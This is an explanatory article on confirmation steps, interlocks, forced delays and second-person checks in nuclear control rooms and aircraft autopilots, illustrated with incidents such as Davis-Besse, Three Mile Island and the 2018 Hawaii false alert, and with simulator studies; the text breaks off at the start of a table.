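# Mandatory confirmation steps in nuclear control rooms and aircraft autopilots

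## What is a mandatory confirmation step, and which errors can it stop?

A mandatory confirmation step requires a person to confirm an action before a machine carries it out. Most computer users have seen one in the "Are you sure?" box that appears when they delete a file. Designers put similar steps into nuclear control rooms, airliner cockpits and chemical plants, before actions that are dangerous or expensive to get wrong.

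An operator of a catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels, meant to lower its temperature from 982 to 980 degrees Fahrenheit but typed 908 and immediately pressed Enter. The control system adopted 908 as its setpoint (the value it works to maintain), slammed valves shut and reversed the flow in part of the unit. At another plant, an operator who meant to raise a feed rate from 75 to 100 gallons a minute typed 1,000, and the feed valve opened all the way. Both cases appear in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Soft Controls*, which Stubler, O'Hara and Kramer (2000) wrote to help the regulator's staff review control-room designs.

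A soft control is one that works through software, such as an on-screen button or a key whose effect depends on context. In an older nuclear control room, each pump and valve has its own switch in its own place on a panel, and that switch does only one thing. An operator turning a dial between 982 and 908 also has to pass through the values in between, which gives them a chance to see or feel a mistake. Typing a number gives them no such chance, so designers who replace dials with keyboards have to provide it in another way.

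### Ways to hold an action back

Stubler and colleagues distinguish two steps that people conflate in ordinary speech. A verification step is an extra input that completes an action, such as pressing Enter after typing a number, with no message to answer. A confirmation step shows the person a message about what they have just entered and waits for a reply. By these definitions, the cracker already had a verification step, which the operator completed in the same burst of typing as the wrong number.

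Inspection and transfer steps require more work. The system holds the input where it can do no harm, so that the operator or a colleague can check it, and a separate action then sends it to the live system. At one plant, operators update a safety protection system every month with values that determine when it will shut the plant down. They type the new values into a table that also shows the minimum, maximum and current values. When they are satisfied, they open a different display page and send the data in a series of deliberate steps, and they can stop at any of them.

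Some devices prevent errors without asking the operator to confirm anything. An interlock blocks an action until stated conditions are met or earlier steps are done. A lockout rejects an input, for instance one outside a permitted range or too far from the last value entered. A lock-in keeps an operation going by ignoring commands to end it early, and a nuclear plant may use one on safety injection, the emergency system that pumps water into the reactor. The great advantage of these devices is that they don't depend on the operator's attention, though the designer must have anticipated the error.

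An interlock can block an action that an operator needs in an emergency. Stubler and colleagues cite an example from the human-error researchers Senders and Moray. Lowering an airliner's landing gear at high speed can tear it off, so an interlock might be designed to prevent it. But when a Boeing 727 dropped thousands of feet in turbulence, the pilot lowered the gear, against standard procedure, and it acted as an airbrake that let him regain control. The guidelines therefore advise designers to let operators override such interlocks unless there is a clear safety reason not to.

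A forced delay sets a minimum time between a request for an action and its execution or approval. A mild example is the recycle folder, which holds a deleted file for a time before the computer erases it. Designers can also slow the machinery, by limiting how fast a valve can move, so that an operator has time to see an error take effect and reverse it. In one emergency shutdown, an operator set a flow controller to zero, a 12-inch valve slammed closed, and the shock in the pipe ripped a line off a distillation column. The operator meant to enter zero and would have answered yes to "Are you sure?", whereas a slower valve addresses the actual problem, which was how fast the valve closed.

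Last, a second-person check requires somebody else to agree before the action takes effect.

### Slips, mistakes and mode errors

Which of these devices helps depends on the kind of error. In *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman defined a slip as an error in which the user's intention was proper but the result did not match it. Typing 908 instead of the intended 980 is a slip. A mistake is a wrong intention carried out as planned. For example, an operator misreads the state of the plant, decides on the wrong temperature and types it correctly. Slips are often errors of skilled people, because they can carry out a well-practised sequence with little conscious attention while thinking about something else.

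The difference between slips and mistakes matters because a confirmation step prompts people to compare what they entered with what they meant to enter. An attentive person can notice a slip this way because the two differ, but this comparison doesn't reveal a mistake because the two match.

A confirmation step failed to stop the false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. Wiley (2018) told the Federal Communications Commission in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* that a supervisor started an unannounced drill by playing a recording to the officers on duty. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but it also contained the sentence "This is not a drill." One warning officer reported hearing that sentence but not the rest. The officer chose the live-alert template from a menu that held both live and test messages, and the software displayed the prompt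 "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked yes. The state issued a correction over the same alerting systems 38 minutes later.

By the officer's own account, this was a mistake, which the prompt could not have stopped. Wiley cautioned that because the officer had refused an interview, investigators could not rule out that the officer had understood the drill and picked the wrong template. In its final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the commission accepts that the officer believed the threat was real. The prompt would also have done little to stop a slip, because it used the same wording for tests and live alerts and gave the officer no further chance to read the message. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) points out that software built like this could easily lead to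 slips, whatever happened that morning.

A mode is a system state that determines what a given input does. A mode error is a slip in which someone enters an input that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. An airliner's autopilot, which steers the aircraft towards targets that the pilots set, has many modes. In 1990 the pilots of an Airbus entered "33", intending a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The system was in a mode that treated those digits as 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft went well below its minimum descent altitude before the crew caught the error. A prompt that repeated "33" back to them would have looked correct. The manufacturer's remedy was closer to a lockout than to a confirmation step. The descent-rate mode now requires four digits, so the system can reject a two-digit angle.

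Making the mode hard to overlook also helps. In a 1990 experiment described by Stubler and colleagues, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton had people switch between moving around a text and inserting words into it. In one condition the screen turned pink in insert mode, and in another the user had to hold down a foot pedal to stay in that mode. Both signals reduced mode errors, but the pink screen did not further help expert users who had the pedal. One explanation the experimenters offered is that people can look away from a screen but can hardly fail to notice that they are holding down a pedal.

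Stubler and colleagues found few empirical studies of soft controls in process plants, so the judgements below are based on how each device works, not on measurements of how many errors it catches.

| Device | Slips | Mistakes | Mode errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification step | Some, if the person looks before pressing | No | Rarely |
| Confirmation step | Yes, if the message shows what is wrong | Rarely | Only if the message names the mode |
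| Inspection and transfer steps | Yes, especially wrong numbers | Some, if reference values or a reviewer expose them | If the display shows what the value will control |
| Interlock or lockout | Those the designer foresaw | Those the designer foresaw | If each mode accepts a different format |
| Lock-in | Accidental stop commands | Deliberate but premature stop commands | Stop commands meant for another mode |
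| Forced delay | Those the person notices in time | If new information arrives in time | If the effect becomes visible in time |
| Second-person check | Yes, if the second person looks at the input | Yes, if the second person understands the situation differently | If the second person checks the mode |

Lockouts deserve more credit than they usually get. In 1988 a ground controller left one letter out of a command to the Soviet spacecraft Phobos 1, which set off a test sequence meant only for use on the ground. The spacecraft began to tumble and never recovered. A journalist called this bad luck, and Norman, in an essay on blame, asked why nobody called it bad design. A lockout that blocked ground-test commands in flight would have stopped the test sequence however tired or distracted the controller was.

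### Why people say yes to the wrong thing

Even against slips, a prompt or an extra keystroke can fail, and Stubler and colleagues give two reasons.

People learn to perform a confirmation step as part of the action it is meant to check. At a chemical plant that the safety engineer Trevor Kletz and colleagues described, the computer displayed each entry for checking after the operator pressed Enter, and acted only when the operator pressed Enter again. After a while, new operators learned to type the value and press Enter twice, without checking it in between. This is an anecdote from one plant, but it is easy to believe, and experimenters have since measured habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt that people have seen many times. Kletz suggested making the second action different from the first, for example by requiring the operator to move the cursor before pressing Enter. This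 interrupts the habit of pressing Enter twice, at least until moving the cursor becomes a habit too.

The other weakness is harder to design away. Norman imagined a user who tells a computer to remove a file called "My-most-important-work". The computer asks twice whether the user is certain. The user says yes both times and sees the mistake only after the file is gone. The user answered truthfully, because they did want to delete a file, but their attention was on the deletion and the error was in the choice of file. The timing doesn't help either, because the question comes right after the choice, when the user is most content with it.

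Norman calls the underlying difficulty the problem of levels. A single act has many true descriptions. A reactor operator who presses a key may also be typing a 9, entering a valve position, closing a bypass valve and switching the plant from its auxiliary to its main feedwater system (feedwater is the water that the plant boils into steam). An operator who types that 9 into the controls of the wrong valve has still typed the intended number, so they will answer yes when asked whether 9 is correct, and the confirmation will not stop the error.

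People also tend to look for their errors from the bottom up. Norman's example is a driver whose key will not open the car. The driver tries again, turns the key over, tries another key, shakes the door, decides the lock is broken and walks round to the other side, and only then notices that it is somebody else's car.

Stubler and colleagues want a confirmation message to draw attention to the object, the action, the size of the change and its possible consequences. For the catalytic cracker, the message could name the unit and warn that 908 is 74 degrees below the present temperature. This seems clearly better than "Are you sure?", but Stubler and colleagues list confirmation messages among the topics that still need research.

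Norman preferred to do without the confirmation question, since software doesn't need to ask before deleting a file that the user can restore. Microsoft similarly advises software designers that the need for a confirmation sometimes points to a flaw in the design, and that confirmations suit actions that have significant consequences or are hard to undo. This advice works well for files but much less well for a reactor, where reversing a change can upset the plant a second time. Control rooms therefore have a good reason to keep confirmation steps that an office program could drop.

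### Whose action it is, and who agrees to it

So far, the person who confirms an action has mostly been the person who took it. This arrangement is the weakest against mistakes, because the same misunderstanding that leads someone to take an action also leads them to confirm it.

A second person may not share the first person's misunderstanding. In Hawaii, other officers in the room had heard the word "exercise" and knew that no missile was coming. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) testified to the US Senate that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, since only one employee believed the threat was real. The state now requires two officers to validate every alert and test. McGinnis's argument is sound for that morning, but a second sign-off would not have helped if the other officers had missed the same words.

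When a machine proposes an action, management by consent requires a person to agree before the machine acts, while management by exception lets it act unless a person objects. SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, reproduces a scale of automation levels that puts the two next to each other. At level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts by itself. If the person is busy or looking elsewhere and doesn't respond, the action goes ahead only under management by exception.

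Consenting to a machine's proposal also takes a different kind of thinking from confirming one's own entry. People can check their own entry against what they meant, but they have to judge whether a machine's proposal is a good one, often using information from the same machine. Experiments can test whether pilots do this reliably. Users of software agents that ask for approval of each command are in the same position.

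Sometimes the mode changes without anyone asking for it at that moment. Autopilots change mode by themselves when the aircraft reaches a target that the pilots programmed earlier. Stubler and colleagues describe a similar event at a boiling-water reactor, a type that makes its steam inside the reactor vessel. The power supply to a control circuit failed briefly, and the controls of the pumps that feed water to the reactor switched from automatic to manual. The water level rose until a high-level alarm sounded.

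Plant staff also told Stubler and colleagues about control systems in which a blocked command can start by itself, without notice, once the condition that blocked it has cleared. By then the operator may have forgotten giving it. The guidelines call for a separate human action before any such command resumes and, where a system can change modes by itself, a display that keeps operators aware of the current mode.

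## How do nuclear control rooms make operators confirm an action?

Nuclear control rooms make protective actions easier to start than to block or stop. An operator can usually shut a reactor down with one or two hand movements, without having to answer a prompt. To block a shutdown signal in advance, or to stop emergency cooling once it has begun, the operator may have to use a key, take several separate actions, wait a minute or wait until the plant is in a particular state. Confirmation steps in the strict sense, in which the operator replies to a message, are used mostly for ordinary adjustments such as changing the flow through a pump.

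### Starting a protective action

Operators stop the nuclear reaction quickly by inserting the control rods, which absorb neutrons. The industry calls this a trip or a scram. In a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to prevent boiling, electric drives hold the rods above the core. According to the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training text, the protection logic opens the reactor trip breakers when it detects an unsafe condition. The drives then lose power and the rods fall into the core. An operator in a Westinghouse plant can also trip the reactor by hand with either of two switches.

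NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, describes the arrangement in more detail for a hypothetical pressurised-water plant. Two trip breakers sit in series, so opening either one cuts the power to the rod drives. While the reactor runs, a live coil in each breaker holds back a spring-loaded plunger. If the coil loses its voltage, the breaker opens, so a failed power supply shuts the reactor down. To restart the reactor, operators must reset the breakers by hand before they can withdraw the rods, and the breakers will not reset until somebody has corrected the condition that caused the trip.

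The same document lists damage to the core and to the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in, among the possible losses if the shutdown system fails to trip the reactor when it should. The losses from a needless trip are revenue and reputation. The document covers a single system in an invented plant, but real plants face a similar imbalance, which explains why a confirmation message before a manual trip would do more harm than good. The plant's risk model also counts the manual trip as a backup for the automatic one, and anything that delays the operator makes that backup less effective.

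Boiling-water reactors use water pressure to drive the rods in. Idaho National Laboratory's *General Electric (GE) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes two trip systems, A and B, which release the air that keeps the scram valves shut. A full scram needs both systems, so at many General Electric plants the operator presses one button for each. On some designs the operator must also turn a collar around the button to arm it before pressing. The collar protects against accidental presses. Turning it adds perhaps a second, because the operator has no message to read and is not prompted to reconsider.

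Containment spray is harder to start. In Westinghouse plants, the operator has to turn two switches at the same time. The spray showers the inside of the containment with water to lower the pressure after an accident, and starting it by mistake would drench the equipment there. How easy an action is to start therefore seems to depend on how harmful a needless start would be, and not only on whether the action is protective.

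For other switches, a physical guard may be enough. NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700, 2020), which the regulator's staff use to review control rooms, list several options. Designers can recess a control, shield it or put a hinged cover over it. They can also require an extra movement, such as a pull or a sideways push, or make the operator use a related control first. The guidelines reject safety wires and lock wires, and an open cover must not get in the way of the switch beneath it or neighbouring switches. If an operator must move a switch through its positions in strict order, a lock should stop the switch at each position until the operator takes a new action.

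All of these guards protect against accidental touches. An operator who lifts the cover from the wrong switch gets only a brief chance to notice the error.

### Blocking protection and ending it

Operators sometimes have good reason to turn off a protective function. During startup of a pressurised-water reactor, its most sensitive neutron detectors, called source-range detectors, would trip the reactor (shut it down automatically) when power passed their limit, even if nothing was wrong. Westinghouse plants therefore use a permissive, a signal that allows an action only under specified plant conditions. The operator can block the source-range trip once at least one of two less sensitive detectors shows that power has passed a set level. If power falls below that level again, the trip becomes active again automatically.

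Other permissives require no operator action. Below about 10% power, the logic automatically blocks several trips, including those for low pressure and for loss of coolant flow in more than one loop, and restores them as power rises. The restoration is automatic because an operator who had to restore each trip by hand would eventually forget one.

In boiling-water reactors built by General Electric, a key-locked switch selects one of four modes, each with its own set of active trips. The NRC guidelines describe what each mode does. In run mode, the trips based on average power are active and those meant for low power are bypassed. Shutdown mode starts a scram, which shuts the reactor down, at any pressure. If the pressure is below 1,055 pounds per square inch, it also bypasses two trips, one for isolation of the main steam lines and one for low vacuum in the condenser. A supervisor can hold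 the key to control who may turn the switch.

Newer designs put similar conditions into software. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two advanced boiling-water reactors planned in Texas, describes manual switches that modify the trip logic for special operation, maintenance, testing and reset. Separate bypass units apply interlock logic, so the operator's request alone is not enough. Westinghouse describes a protection system for pressurised-water plants that lets operators block, reset or manually start only certain functions from the control board.

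Operators in Westinghouse plants have to wait before they can end safety injection. The injection signal latches once it appears, a lock-in that keeps injection running even if the low pressure that caused it returns to normal. A timer forces a delay, typically about a minute, before the operator can reset the signal. The reset gives the operator control of the pumps again but doesn't stop them, so the operator then stops each one separately.

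The drawback is that resetting the signal after a trip also prevents injection from restarting automatically until somebody closes the trip breakers again. If the plant's condition worsens before then, the operator has to start injection by hand. Emergency procedures therefore list the conditions that the plant must meet before anyone stops the pumps. The lock-in prevents the operator from acting on a wrong judgement in the first minute, but it doesn't check whether the plant meets those conditions.

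Designers can also create a lock-in by accident. Stubler and colleagues point out that if a system has no cancel or abort command, an operator who starts an operation by mistake can only wait for it to finish.

### One soft control, from selection to execution

Suppose an operator wants to raise the flow through a pump, P213, from 95 to 100 units. The sequence below combines features that Stubler and colleagues describe in process plants with features the NRC recommends.

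| Stage | What the display shows | What the operator can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A diagram of pumps, pipes and valves, in which the symbol for P213 changes colour when touched | The selection, by sliding the finger off the symbol before lifting it |
| Input | A window for P213 with the present flow, the present setpoint, and the normal and alarm limits | The new number, which has not reached the control system |
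| Inspection | The name of the pump, the change from 95 to 100 and its likely effect on the plant | The whole change, or just the number if it needs correcting |
| Execution | A notice that the system has received the command, then the flow as it approaches 100 | Only what has not happened yet, by entering a new command |

Small design details affect whether operators can cancel an action in practice. Some touch screens select a symbol as soon as a finger lands on it, which leaves the operator no time to correct a misplaced finger. Laboratory studies and operating experience both showed that this leads to accidental activation. Stubler and colleagues therefore prefer screens that select a symbol only when the finger lifts off it.

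The input window may open on a different screen from the diagram, and input windows look much alike. The guidelines call for a label with the component's identification code, and suggest showing the components just before and after it in the pipe. The window can also appear to pop out of the symbol the operator touched and drop back into it on closing. These cues give an operator who has called up the wrong pump a chance to notice the mistake before typing anything.

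The operator can enter the number by typing it or pressing arrow buttons. In one vendor's system, a single arrow changes the value by a small step and a double arrow by a larger one, with standard settings of 2, 3, 5 or 10% of the instrument's range. A large change takes many presses or a long hold, which gives the operator a feel for its size. Typing doesn't, but a bar chart showing the new value beside the current one can partly compensate.

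The operator then presses Enter, which should be a separate action from typing the number, and inspects a confirmation message that describes the change. For complicated entries, or those that could seriously affect safety, the guidelines suggest inspection and transfer steps instead of a single message.

The NRC wants each option for leaving or backing up in a sequence to have its own control and a distinct name. "Cancel" erases the changes and restores the display to its previous state, "back" returns to the previous step without erasing anything, and "suspend" keeps half-finished work for later. If restarting the sequence would lose what the operator has entered, the operator should have to confirm the restart. A suspended task should leave a reminder on the screen, because operators in computerised control rooms told Stubler and colleagues that they forgot tasks once the display was gone.

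After the operator confirms, the control system reads the command at its next scan, perhaps half a second later, and the pump begins to respond. If the designer has limited the rate of change, the operator can watch the flow change and reverse the command early. But some changes take several hours to reach the setpoint, and by then the operator may have forgotten that the change is under way or that another action is due when it finishes.

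Soft controls create hazards that were rare when each pump had its own switch. Two operators at different workstations can open the same soft control, and one can unknowingly undo what the other has just confirmed. The guidelines call for a clear indication of who has control, and another before someone else takes over. An operator who forgets to deselect a pump after using it may send the next command to that pump as well. Some touch screens keep accepting input after the display fails, so touching a blank screen can send a valid command. Requiring separate steps to select and activate a control makes this less likely.

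### What the guidelines ask of a designer

The guidelines in NUREG-0700 are not law, and NRC staff may accept a design that departs from them. Most of its soft-control guidelines come from work that Stubler and colleagues did twenty years earlier.

The guideline is less specific than the research behind it. Stubler and colleagues wanted a confirmation message to cover the object, the action, its size and its consequences. The guideline says only that, when feasible, confirmation steps should draw attention to the goal of the action as well as the action itself. A designer could satisfy it with a message such as "Increase cooling flow?", which names a goal but not the pump or the size of the change, and slips often occur in those details. Both documents also tell designers to weigh the benefit of a confirmation step against the time it takes the operator.

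The guidelines are stricter for interlocks, lockouts and lock-ins. The display should show which action the system has blocked and which conditions caused the block, because an operator who sees no explanation may mistake the block for an equipment fault and try to bypass it. The system should also log every activation. NUREG-0700 keeps the earlier rule that a blocked action needs a new command once the block clears.

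The guidelines let operators override these devices in most cases, but the override can require effort. Stubler and colleagues cite the MD-11 airliner, whose pilots can override an automatic protection by applying extra force to the controls. The reactor's guarded switches work on the same principle, leaving the action possible but hard to do by accident.

Designers can limit the rate of response by writing a maximum rate into the software or fitting a physical restriction, such as an orifice in a pipe. The need for such limits is more pressing with digital controls, which can act on a wrong number faster than the older analogue equipment did. Designers must not rely on a limit alone, and the slower response must not harm the plant's operation or safety. For example, a limit on how fast the operator can raise a routine setpoint is easy to defend, but the same limit on an emergency cooling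 valve would be dangerous.

Under the NRC guidelines, a control system may correct a misspelt command to open a display, but it should not correct a command that operates the plant, because it might replace a valid entry with a wrong one. For plant commands, the guidelines recommend warnings and confirmation steps, which leave the choice with the operator.

### Acknowledgements and hold points

Operators do much of their work from written procedures, which can require confirmation just as the controls can. In a paper procedure, operators mark or sign each step. A computer-based procedure can also read the plant's instruments, check whether a step's conditions are met and recommend what to do next. The NRC guidelines distinguish systems that only advise the operator, for example to start a pump, from those that share a function with the operator or carry it out automatically.

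Under the guidelines, the operator should acknowledge each step, and each recommendation to leave a procedure or move to another, so that they stay aware of where the procedure stands. An acknowledgement differs from an ordinary confirmation step because the operator is responding to the computer's assessment rather than their own entry, so it is worth little unless the operator can check that assessment. The guidelines therefore recommend letting the operator see the values and logic behind the assessment and override it. They warn in particular about logic simpler than an operator's own reasoning. The computer may treat a step as satisfied because nobody programmed in a condition that any experienced operator would consider.

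The guidelines' example of an acknowledgement is pressing the Return key. This looks weak for a long procedure, where an operator might press the same key dozens of times, nearly always correctly. It encourages the habit that led operators at Kletz's chemical plant to press Enter twice without looking. Other provisions may help. The operator sets the pace, and the system warns if an entry conflicts with its own evaluation. The warning must not discourage the operator from going ahead, and training should make clear that operators may disagree with the computer.

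Ulrich, Folk and colleagues describe in *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors* (2026) how they converted three paper procedures to digital form for DOME, a test bed for small experimental reactors at Idaho National Laboratory. The wording transferred easily, but the procedure writer also had to decide which steps need an acknowledgement, what the operator must type, which entries the system records and where the procedure branches. These questions had not come up on paper, and by answering them the procedure writer in effect designs the confirmation steps.

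Digital procedures also make changes harder to review. A writer could remove a required acknowledgement or alter a branch without changing the visible text, so a reviewer comparing two printouts would see no difference. Ulrich and colleagues settled on fixed PDF copies for review and record-keeping, and argue that the review process has to expose changes in the logic as well as in the text. Their system was a prototype, and they did not set out to measure whether operators performed better with it. Experience elsewhere is also limited. They say that only one US commercial nuclear plant uses a digital procedure, but give no source.

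A hold point is stronger than an acknowledgement because the automation stops there. The NRC guidelines describe new reactors that divide startup into several sequences. The operator authorises the first, and the automation carries it out and stops. The operator checks the result before authorising the next. This is management by consent, which the NRC calls operation by consent. At each hold point, the display should show which tasks are finished, which remain and whether the plant meets the conditions to continue. It should also list the operator's options, which may include returning to an earlier task or skipping one, and the result of each.

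The operator may be able to switch the same startup to what the NRC calls operation by exception. The automation then checks its own work after each sequence and continues unless it detects something unexpected. This removes routine approvals, which is attractive if operators have stopped reading them. However, the operator is alerted only to problems the automation can recognise. Hold points make most sense where a person can see something the automation can't, such as the position of a valve that has no sensor.

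The most urgent actions start automatically, without the operator's consent. The guidelines say operators should be able to redirect or stop most automation, except where it is mandatory or the task is beyond what operators can do. They give a scram and the start of emergency core cooling as examples, because people could not carry these out reliably in the time available. The operator's main role in these cases is to step in if the automation fails.

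Some new designs remove the need for operators to act early in an accident. GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 7* (2025) describes a small boiling-water reactor that relies largely on passive safety features. In the accidents it must be designed to withstand, the reactor requires no operator action for 72 hours, so a confirmation step cannot delay the early response. Operators could still make errors during normal running, maintenance and testing, which are the activities in which they would have reason to bypass a protective function.

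## What have nuclear incidents and simulator studies shown about confirmation?

Past incidents in nuclear plants suggest that a well-worded confirmation step can stop a mistyped number or a press of the wrong button, but not an action based on a misunderstanding of the plant's condition. Simulator studies suggest that when trained crews make errors operating equipment, they have usually omitted an action, which a confirmation step can't catch because there is no command to confirm.

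### A mistyped setpoint at a boiling-water reactor

The strongest case for confirmation comes from an event that Stubler and colleagues describe in their study of soft controls. A boiling-water reactor was running at 68% power while staff tested new digital drives for its recirculation pumps, which push water through the core. In this type of reactor, pumping water faster raises the power.

The staff were preparing to raise the flow from 51 to 53%. They planned to type the command for returning to 51% in advance, so that they could reverse the change just by pressing Enter if the new drives caused electrical harmonics, a distortion of the power supply. But the operator transposed the digits, presumably typing 15 for 51, and pressed Enter by accident. Flow and power dropped. The staff saw the error at once and typed the correct value, which raised the power again. The wrong entry changed reactor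 power by 15 percent in 40 seconds.

Neither slip would have mattered much alone. If the digits had been right, pressing Enter by accident would have changed the flow by at most two percentage points. The wrong digits would have had no effect until someone pressed Enter, though that might have happened during an electrical problem.

Stubler and colleagues give three reasons why a confirmation step might have prevented the event:

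- The control system would not have acted immediately after the accidental key press.
- The message could have drawn attention to the value, which was not the one the operator meant to type.
- The message could have drawn attention to the size of the change, by warning that the new value was a large decrease and might upset the plant.

The first reason is the most convincing. This operator had not meant to execute anything, so the prompt would have come as a surprise, and the operator would have been unlikely to confirm out of habit. The other two reasons depend on the prompt's wording and on whether the operator reads it.

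A confirmation step would also have prevented the staff from reversing the change with a single key, as they wanted to. Someone could have kept that option by checking the stored command before the test began, when nobody was in a hurry. This check would have caught the transposed digits, and a guard over the Enter key could have prevented the accidental press.

### Davis-Besse: the right plan and the wrong buttons

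At Davis-Besse, a pressurised-water plant in Ohio, an operator chose the right action, got permission for it and then pressed the wrong buttons. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped at 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, with the reactor at 90% power. Half a minute later the reactor shut down automatically because of high pressure. The main steam valves then closed when they should not have, which cut off the steam that drove the second pump. In a plant of this design, the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, can boil dry in as little as five minutes without feedwater.

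A protection system was due to start the auxiliary feedwater pumps when the water level fell low enough. Operators had learned in training to trip by hand any system they expected to trip automatically. One of them asked the shift supervisor for permission, received it and went to a panel at the back of the control room with five identical pairs of buttons at knee height. The operator pressed the top pair, for low steam pressure, instead of the fourth pair, for low water level. Low pressure in both steam generators indicates broken steam lines, so the system cut off auxiliary feedwater to both, as designed.

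The plant's records show that the operator had little to gain by pressing the buttons, because the protection system would have given the right command on its own within seconds. One channel had already tripped automatically on low level four seconds before the operator acted, and the other did so five seconds afterwards. The operator's low-pressure command took priority over both.

The shift supervisor corrected the command about a minute later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's investigators concluded that the error would have had no significant consequences if the equipment had then worked. However, two isolation valves failed to reopen, and both auxiliary pumps had shut down because their turbines ran too fast. Staff had to run to the equipment and restore it by hand, and the plant had no source of feedwater for nearly 12 minutes.

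The supervisor's permission was a second-person check on the operator's plan, which was sound. It came before the operator reached the panel, so it could not catch a slip in choosing the buttons. A prompt such as "Trip the system?" would not have caught the slip either. A warning that the command would cut off auxiliary feedwater to both steam generators would probably have alerted the operator, who was trying to start that feedwater, and would have taken only a few seconds to read.

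The investigators pointed to a simpler design for starting the auxiliary feedwater system (AFWS), a button labelled "AFWS—Push to Start". This seems better than any confirmation prompt, since operators would not have to work out which of five signals will indirectly start the pumps. An interlock could also have rejected a low-pressure command while the measured pressure was normal, but it would have blocked an operator who needed that command because a steam line had broken and a faulty gauge still showed normal pressure.

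Other safeguards slowed the recovery. The valves that had failed to reopen were chained and locked, and the only way into the auxiliary pump room was through a padlocked hatch. One operator worried that a plastic key card, a type known to break, would fail at one of the locked doors. The plant also had an electric feedwater pump that did not need steam. Until that January, operators could start it from the control room with a single switch. Staff had since closed four of its valves and removed its fuses because a burst in its pipes could have endangered the rooms that housed the auxiliary pumps. The assistant shift supervisor reopened the valves and replaced the fuses in about four minutes, a job that had taken other operators 15 to 20 minutes in walk-throughs. Each barrier may have had good reasons behind it, but together they made the crew's success depend on how fast people could run and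 find keys.

The crew also hesitated to use feed-and-bleed, a backup cooling method in which they would pump water straight into the reactor's cooling system and let it out through open valves. The procedure required it if both steam generators went dry. One operator described the method as drastic. It would have released radioactive coolant inside the containment building and kept the plant shut for days of cleaning. An operator recommended it anyway, and the operations superintendent told the shift supervisor by telephone to prepare for it if an auxiliary pump was not cooling a steam generator within a minute. The supervisor waited for the staff to restore feedwater.

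Both steam generators met the procedure's definition of dry at 1:48:51, and the electric pump began to deliver water at 1:51:30. The supervisor could not have known with any certainty when the generators reached that point, because the 8-inch limit was hard to read on a gauge that ran from 0 to 250 inches, and the display meant to supply this information was out of service. The wait ended well, and the supervisor told investigators that they would have started feed-and-bleed if it had become necessary. However, a prompt listing the consequences of feed-and-bleed would have given the supervisor one more reason to wait when the procedure called for action.

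### Three Mile Island: confirming a wrong diagnosis

On 28 March 1979, main feedwater stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in its cooling system. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed the command sent to the valve, not its position. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but water was still escaping through it.

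Emergency injection started automatically within minutes. The reactor was losing water through the top of the pressuriser, a tank in which a cushion of steam controls the pressure of the cooling system. This outflow, together with steam forming elsewhere in the system, raised the water level in the pressuriser. The operators saw that the level was high and rising, concluded that the system held too much water, and cut the injection back. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve that stopped the leak, and about half of the core melted.

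Reducing emergency injection was a mistake, not a slip. The operators intended to do it, so they would have said yes to any prompt asking them to confirm it. A second operator looking at the same level and light would probably have agreed.

A forced delay would not have helped much either. The operators cut the flow a few minutes after injection began. By then, the one-minute timer used in Westinghouse plants would already have run out, and the readings they trusted were still just as misleading.

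The operators needed to see the evidence that contradicted their diagnosis. The coolant's pressure and temperature together showed that it was close to boiling, which should not happen in a system with too much water. A message pointing this out might have made them reconsider. An interlock that prevented them from reducing injection under those conditions would have been more reliable, although it would need an override in case its instruments failed.

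The 1985 event at Davis-Besse shows that better instruments help only if operators look at them. A relief valve failed to close fully. As at Three Mile Island, the indicator in front of the operator showed that the valve had been signalled to close, not its actual position. The plant had installed an acoustic monitor after Three Mile Island that could show whether the valve was shut, but the operator did not look at it. The operator judged from a steady pressuriser level that the valve had closed, and blamed the falling pressure on either the pressuriser's spray valve or the return of feedwater. The operator then closed the spray valve and a block valve in the relief line as a precaution. The diagnosis was wrong, but closing the block valve had little downside, was easy to reverse, and was right under either explanation.

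Crews in simulators seldom correct a wrong diagnosis. Kim, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating Recovery Failure Probabilities in Off-normal Situations from Full-Scope Simulator Data*, studied records of 223 training sessions in which working operators handled emergencies and other abnormal events. Eight of the crews' 30 diagnoses were wrong. The person who made the error corrected it in two cases, and nobody corrected it in the other six. No colleague pointed out any of the eight errors. Eight errors are too few for a precise rate, but the result fits what happened at Three Mile Island, where the operators shared a mistaken understanding of the plant's condition.

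### Errors with soft controls in the laboratory

In *Basic Human Error Probabilities in Advanced MCRs when Using Soft Control* (2012), Jang, Lee and colleagues in Korea counted the errors that 21 nuclear engineering students made with soft controls during a simulated steam generator tube rupture, in which reactor coolant leaks into the steam system. The students omitted an operation in about 0.4% of opportunities, compared with 1% in a standard handbook based on conventional control rooms. They chose the wrong object in 0.9%, compared with 0.3 or 0.5% in the handbook, a difference within the handbook's margin of uncertainty. Jang and colleagues concluded that soft controls reduce omissions and make no significant difference to wrong choices. The conclusion about omissions is tentative because the students made only five.

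In a larger experiment, 48 students, again in nuclear engineering, performed tasks from several kinds of accident. *SCHEME (Soft Control Human error Evaluation MEthod) for advanced MCR HRA* (Jang, Jung and Seong, 2015) defines eight types of error and gives counts for all except delayed operations. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how each error arises, which the experiment did not test.

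| Error | Errors / opportunities | Estimated rate | Could a confirmation message reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
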